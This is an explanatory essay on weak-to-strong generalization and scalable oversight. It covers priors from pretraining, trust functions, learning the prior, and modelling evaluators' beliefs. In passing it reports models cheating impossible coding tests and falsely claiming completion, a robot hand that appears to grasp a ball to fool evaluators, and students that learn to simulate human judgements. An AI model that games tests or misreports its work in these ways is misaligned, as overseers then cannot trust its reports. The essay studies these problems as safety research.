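The supervisor's opinion seems to pass this test. We can measure it by asking her, and if she answers on a scale of one to ten, her ratings have an average and an ordinary error bar. Whether the diamond is in the vault is harder to measure, which is why the problem arose. A student trained only on labels has no other measurements to explain. If it also had to account for what people find when they open the vault and examine the stone, a theory about diamonds would probably explain those findings more simply than a theory about opinions.

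Scorzato also says that a solution only needs to be a general rule that reproduces the choices on which scientists broadly agree. It doesn't have to show that those choices will lead to correct predictions. This is a reasonable aim for the philosophy of science, where Scorzato says no solution is widely accepted after 70 years. It is less useful for training a student, because a rule chosen to match scientists' judgements could reproduce any mistakes they share.

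### What the riddle does not show

Goodman's argument is about what the data can justify, and it doesn't imply that learners choose badly. People have always expected emeralds to stay green, and they will presumably be right in 2030. Similarly, a student whose prior favours "the program works" will learn that concept from correct labels on short programs and can then apply it to long ones. Goodman's argument gives no reason to think such students are rare.

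Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that simple training would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. At the end of 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some strategy works even in the worst case. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the students also avoided enough of their supervisors' labeling errors to outperform them.

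But the riddle means that a student's perfect score on questions the supervisor can check is no evidence about whether it has learned the truth or the supervisor's opinion. Finding out requires questions that the supervisor gets wrong but whose answers are known from another source. For example, an engineer could plant bugs that the supervisor overlooks and see whether the student reports them. A student that reported them would not be imitating this supervisor, but it might still be imitating a more careful one. That supervisor would still miss the bugs that no engineer knows how to plant.

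## Can pretraining be relied on to supply the right prior?

Pretraining gives a student a useful prior for many tasks, but the student still needs an inductive bias, because the counting argument also applies to sequences of tasks and pretraining is in effect a very long sequence.

Pretraining changes where the bias comes from. Image classifiers once relied on visual features that people designed by hand. Ebtekar and colleagues note that networks with few built-in assumptions overtook these classifiers, and that networks with even fewer assumptions have since largely replaced those networks. At each step, designers left more of the bias to the data. But two networks could fit the same corpus perfectly and disagree about everything outside it, so part of the bias must still come from the architecture and the training method.

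The corpus also has to favour some answers over others. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that holds every possible 410-page book. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this library would be useless as background information, because directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself. A corpus helps a student find the truth only if its true statements outnumber the false ones or are written in a recognisably different way.

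### The case for relying on pretraining

Some experiments suggest that most of the student's gain comes from pretraining. In multiple-choice tests reported in *Trust Functions*, a supervisor with 600 million parameters averaged 52.6%. A 14-billion-parameter student from the same family averaged 79.4% before seeing any of the supervisor's labels, 86.0% after training on a random selection of them, and 87.0% after training on true labels. Pretraining alone therefore closed 78% of the gap between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels, and training on the weak labels raised this to 97%.

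Burns and colleagues also cite many studies in which models pretrained on large and varied data coped better with unfamiliar inputs. In some, models fine-tuned on a particular task did worse on such inputs than models that were only prompted, which is a reason to change the pretrained prior as little as possible.

A more general argument relies on real-world patterns being far more compressible than random ones. There are $2^n$ ways to label $n$ yes-or-no questions but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ descriptions of at most $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one labelling in $2^{k-1}$ can be shortened by $k$ bits. Suppose a classifier takes 5,000 bits to describe and correctly labels 95% of 10,000 photographs. Correcting its mistakes takes about 2,900 more bits. The classifier and corrections together take about 2,100 fewer bits than a list of the labels, and fewer than one labelling in $2^{2000}$ can be shortened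 that much.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks share this preference for low complexity, and that this is why one kind of model can learn from so many kinds of data. Ebtekar and colleagues, who discuss this argument, describe one possible mechanism. A wide network with randomly chosen weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. They caution that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, and that nobody has shown how far practical training methods favour short programs in general.

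They also describe networks that learned only from the output of randomly generated programs and still did well on new inputs. The counting argument implies that this data cannot fully explain their success, so the networks must have had a suitable bias before training.

This is a good argument against the uniform prior, because it shows that the world and the learner are both far from uniform. But it doesn't help much in choosing between the truth and the imitation hypothesis, since what a supervisor would say is also a compressible real-world pattern. Many benchmark labels are people's judgements, so a network's success at predicting them is partly evidence that it can learn what people say.

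### How much better could another prior be?

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what Goldblum and colleagues mean by low complexity, since complexity depends on the language of description. They also object that past success can't justify a bias without assuming that the future will resemble the past. Instead of complexity, they propose *accessibility*, which measures how much a learner must add to what it already has to obtain a piece of information. For example, someone who has memorized *Hamlet* can produce the full text given only the words "Text of Hamlet", while someone who has never read it needs the whole text.

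In this framework, a learner's *information vantage point* is everything it already has. The ideal predictor averages the predictions of all possible programs, each of which can look things up from that vantage point, and halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. A student's vantage point would include its pretraining text, or the weights trained on that text.

The main theorem compares this ideal with any rival on a sequence of data $x$. If the loss $L$ is the number of bits a predictor needs to encode $x$, then

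$$L(\text{ideal}, x) - L(\text{rival}, x) \le I(\text{rival's code} : x) + \text{constant}.$$

The term $I$ is the number of bits the rival's code saves in describing $x$ when the vantage point is already given. If a rival encodes 10,000 labels in 300 fewer bits than the ideal does, its code must contain roughly 300 bits about those labels that were not available from the vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information.

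The ideal predictor is not computable, and they describe the evidence that current models resemble it as preliminary. They also say we can't be sure the ideal predictor will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better.

The theorem also applies only to the sequence that the learner observes, which in weak-to-strong training consists of the supervisor's labels. A student close to the ideal would predict those labels about as well as any realistic predictor could, so with enough of them it would learn the supervisor's systematic errors too. The true answers to questions that nobody can check never appear in the sequence, so the theorem gives no guarantee about them.

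### Has the student already read the answers?

The existing experiments may overstate what pretraining can do. One reason is what Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. Their models had read text by people who could already do the tasks at the level the team was trying to elicit. No such text exists for questions beyond human ability. A model might still know the answers, but Burns and colleagues expect this knowledge to be more latent and perhaps harder to elicit.

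In the earlier calculation, the truth started with 1,000 bits more prior weight than the imitation hypothesis and 60 bits less than an unrelated concept, so the student favoured the truth when given between about 100 and 1,385 labels. If the truth has 300 bits less prior weight because nobody has written about it, and the other two hypotheses keep theirs, the range shrinks to between 600 and about 970 labels. If the truth loses more than about 420 bits, no number of labels will lead the student to it, because it falls behind the imitation hypothesis before it gets ahead of the unrelated concept.

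### Do models represent human belief more strongly than truth?

A corpus records what people believed, so where they were wrong, a model pretrained on it may give their opinion more prior weight than the truth. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. If a model were pretrained only on physics text from 1880, its training data would include a great deal about the aether and nothing about relativity.

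The two-world argument also applies to pretraining. If two worlds differ only in the answers to questions that people have always got wrong, and people write the same text in both, pretraining produces the same model in both.

But text also contains records that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as measurements, program outputs and the results of chess games. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. A capable enough model might likewise find that the truth is the simplest explanation of the records it has read, even if no author stated it. Training on human labels could still turn that model into a human simulator.

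Supervisors that are themselves models could also become easier to imitate as more online text comes from them. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognize an author from subtle clues. A student trained on a lot of its supervisor's writing might therefore need only a short description of the supervisor, such as its name, to predict its mistakes. If that description took 50 bits instead of 1,000, the truth's lead in the earlier example would last for about 69 labels instead of 1,385. This is a conjecture, and it depends on how much a model's ordinary writing reveals about its errors on a particular task.

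### Does the gain survive misleading correlations?

A *spurious correlation* links a feature to the answer in the training data although the feature doesn't determine the answer. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. Birds with the unusual background, called the minority group, make up 5% of the original training set.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the minority group's share differs between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels. Their theory covers linear regression on pretrained features. The supervisor and the student can both represent the truth exactly, but the supervisor's features mix more information about the group with the relevant information than the student's do.

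The result is simplest when the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and there are plenty of weak labels. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ the share in the data it labels, and $\eta_t$ the share in the test data. Apart from a common factor, the expected errors are

$$\text{supervisor: } p + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 m, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 m.$$

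Here $p \ge 2$ grows with the amount of group information in the supervisor's features, and $m$ measures how far apart the groups are. The student does best when $\eta_u = \eta_\ell$, because the supervisor's errors then largely average out over the student's inputs. If the mix of groups differs, a consistent error remains that the student can learn.

Suppose $p = 2$, $m = 20$, the supervisor's data was 40% minority and the test data is half minority. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. If the data it labels for the student is also 40% minority, the student's error is 1. If that data is only 10% minority, the student's error is 2.8, and more weak labels will not bring it below the supervisor's. The student does worse than its supervisor whenever the minority share of that data is below about 16%.

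Liu and colleagues then tested five pretrained vision models on four image collections. They left the pretrained features unchanged and trained only the final classifier. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student gained more on average if its own data was closer to balanced. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, the student gained on all four collections if its data was equally skewed, but making its data more balanced reduced the gain.

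Retraining each student on the examples where it was most confident reduced the problem. The retraining used a loss that penalized the student less for confidently contradicting a weak label, and it beat plain training in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. The average relative gain in accuracy was between 4.3% and 11.7%, depending on the collection. For the worst-served group in Waterbirds, the relative gain was 21.1%.

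These students had good pretrained features, but the size of their gain still depended on a match between their inputs and the supervisor's. Someone who knows about the backgrounds can choose the student's inputs to create that match, but nobody can do this deliberately for a correlation they haven't noticed. A similar mismatch might arise when people who learned to judge programs mostly from short examples label long ones.

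### Testing against trusted answers

The most direct way to check a student's prior is to compare its answers with ones the trainer has good reason to trust. This takes fewer trusted answers than one might expect, because the earlier formula for gains from disagreements requires true answers only to estimate $a$, the supervisor's accuracy on the questions where the student disagrees with it.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 185 randomly chosen disputed questions are enough to estimate $a$ to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size. If the supervisor is right on 60 of them, or about 32%, the trainer can be confident that $a$ is below one half and that the student is better.

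Testing the student on a sample of questions with true answers adds new information, but it assumes that the sample resembles the questions the student will face. The trainer also has to avoid choosing a method just because it happens to do well on that sample. Burns and colleagues checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods, so they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. They acknowledge that true labels will not exist for tasks that people can't evaluate. A trainer could test the student on easier questions instead, but the student could get a perfect score on those whether it had learned to give the true answer or the supervisor's opinion.

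### Training on cases that people can check

A trainer can also train the student on trusted answers and hope that it carries the right concept over to harder questions. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine this idea for *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. They are concerned with plans to have AI agents research how to make more advanced AI systems safe.

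A *training proxy* is a task that is related to the true task but has a better training signal. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become very good at the proxy by learning how models behave in those tests, but this may not help with the true task if the tests don't measure honesty well. Finding out whether it helps requires evaluating the agent's work on the true task, which people can't do reliably.

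Some people expect training on a growing range of checkable tasks to carry over to fuzzy ones. Models already write well, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence about tasks people judge badly, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly. They also cite developers' figures for two recent models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Good behaviour on tasks within a model's ability may therefore not extend to tasks beyond it.

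In many fields, later work exposes such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't count on this, because a mistake might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. They see two ways forward when nobody can evaluate the true task. One is a theory of generalization good enough to predict when training on a proxy will carry over to the true task. The other is *scalable oversight*, or helping people judge hard tasks, for instance by splitting them into easier parts. They consider neither adequate yet.

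They suggest studying the problem on stand-ins with known answers. Some tasks are hard for a layperson to judge but easy for an expert, so the expert's judgement can serve as the truth. Other stand-ins could come from research completed after a model's training data ends, which would also reduce pretraining leakage because the model can't have read the results. But people found those results, so tests based on them still can't show what happens on questions people can't answer.

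### Learning when to trust the supervisor

The method in *Trust Functions* uses a small network to estimate, from the supervisor's activations, how likely each weak label is to be correct. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates.

The small network learns from questions with true answers, and these questions can come from a different dataset than the student's. For the multiple-choice tests, it learned from one large collection of questions and chose labels for five others. On average, 98% of the labels it chose were correct. Results were especially good for a 13-billion-parameter student whose supervisor was 43.1% accurate. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 80.9% after training on the weak labels the network chose, and 81.2% after training on true labels.

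On chess puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1% with a supervisor that solved only 6.9% of them, and 39.9% when it trained on an equal number of true labels. The puzzles selected for training with the supervisor's labels tended to be easier. When the recorded correct moves replaced the supervisor's moves on those same puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, so its advantage came mainly from which puzzles it studied. Selection didn't help as much with a different family of models, where a student reached 41.5% on the chosen labels and 54.5% on true ones.

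The new information is a set of true answers that show where the supervisor tends to be wrong. The method assumes that the supervisor's activations show the same signs of error on new questions. This held when the new questions had the same format, but the estimates became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

The trainer can check the assumption with a few true answers from the new task. Suppose that of $n$ such answers with trust scores above some threshold, a share $\hat r$ of the supervisor's labels are wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true share of wrong labels above this threshold is at most

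$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If 2% of 100 checked labels are wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 14%. With 500 checked labels it is about 7.5%. In one test, the team aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and found a threshold that met this target and kept 16.1% of the data. (The bound is for a single threshold chosen in advance, so trying many of them requires a correction.)

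Training the small network would require some true answers. If they are available only for questions that people can judge, the network might learn to recognize the supervisor's ordinary mistakes but still give high scores to mistakes that everyone shares.

### Letting people judge the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Paul Christiano proposed choosing the prior more directly, by having people supply it. Otherwise, when a network learns from one set of questions and then answers a different set, its answers depend on an inductive bias that nobody chose.

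1. A search produces a set of written notes, $Z$, about how the world works.
2. People judge how plausible the notes are. They also judge how probable each known answer would be if the notes were true.
3. The search looks for the notes with the highest total score,

$$\log P_{\text{human}}(Z) + \sum_i \log P_{\text{human}}(y_i \mid x_i, Z).$$

4. People use the best notes to answer a sample of the new questions, and the student trains on these answers.

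The score is calculated using Bayes' rule, with human judgement in place of the network's inductive bias. In the last step, the student learns from the same kind of questions it will have to answer, so it no longer has to extend a concept from one kind to another.

In the bird example, one set of notes might describe beaks and feet, while another describes waterbirds as the birds in front of water. A person would find the second set much less plausible, but enough labels can outweigh that prior. Suppose the first set predicts 90% of the labels correctly and the second predicts 95%. If people assign each set's predictions the matching probability, the second set gains about 0.18 bits per label over the first. After 1,000 photographs, people would still prefer the first set only if they had initially considered it more plausible by a factor of more than about $2^{183}$.

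The new information is people's sense of what is plausible, which is assumed to be a better guide than the network's bias. This is doubtful for questions that people judge badly. For example, many physicists in 1880 would have given a high score to notes that described the aether. The notes might also be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need AI systems to help judge them piece by piece.

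Judging the pieces separately creates a problem that Bowkis and colleagues call correlated uncertainty, and they cite Christiano's proposal as an earlier discussion of it. Suppose ten findings each double the odds that a claim is true. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. But if they all rely on one method that has a 10% chance of being worthless, in which case it would produce the same findings whether or not the claim was true, they multiply the odds by only about 10. Someone who checked each finding carefully but missed that they shared a method would be far too confident.

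### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to correct people's feedback by working out what they thought they were seeing. They use a well-known case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were grasping it. If the trainer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the trainer can treat the reward as evidence that the evaluator values grasping and need not reward the trick.

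The theory describes behaviour by a list of features, such as "reached the ball" and "grasped the ball". A person assigns each feature a value, and the true worth of a behaviour is the sum of the values of the features it has. The person's rating is the sum of the values of the features they *believe* it has. The trainer can solve for the values using the ratings and a model of the person's beliefs.

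Suppose a person gives 3 points to a video in which they believe the hand both reached and grasped the ball. This rating shows what reaching and grasping are worth together but not what each is worth, and more videos that look the same add no information. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. If the person gives 1 point to a video in which they believe the hand reached the ball without grasping it, then reaching must be worth 1 and grasping 2. If the hand in the first video only appeared to grasp the ball, the trainer can now correct that video's rating from 3 to 1.

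More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the videos, combined with suitable weights, can reproduce every possible combination of features. The beliefs don't have to be accurate. Lang and Forré call a belief model with no ambiguity *complete*.

The new assumption is the belief model, which the trainer can't infer from the ratings alone. A trainer who wrongly assumed that the person had seen through the misleading video would conclude from the same 3 points that reaching the ball is worth 3. The trainer also has to know what actually happened, in this case that the hand didn't grasp the ball. So the method can recover what people value from mistaken ratings, but it can't determine whether a long program works if nobody knows.

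Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down all the features people think in. They show that a substitute model can be good enough if it is complete and a linear function translates its features into the person's in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. Such models probably represent human beliefs well, but the correction would then depend on what the model learned in pretraining.
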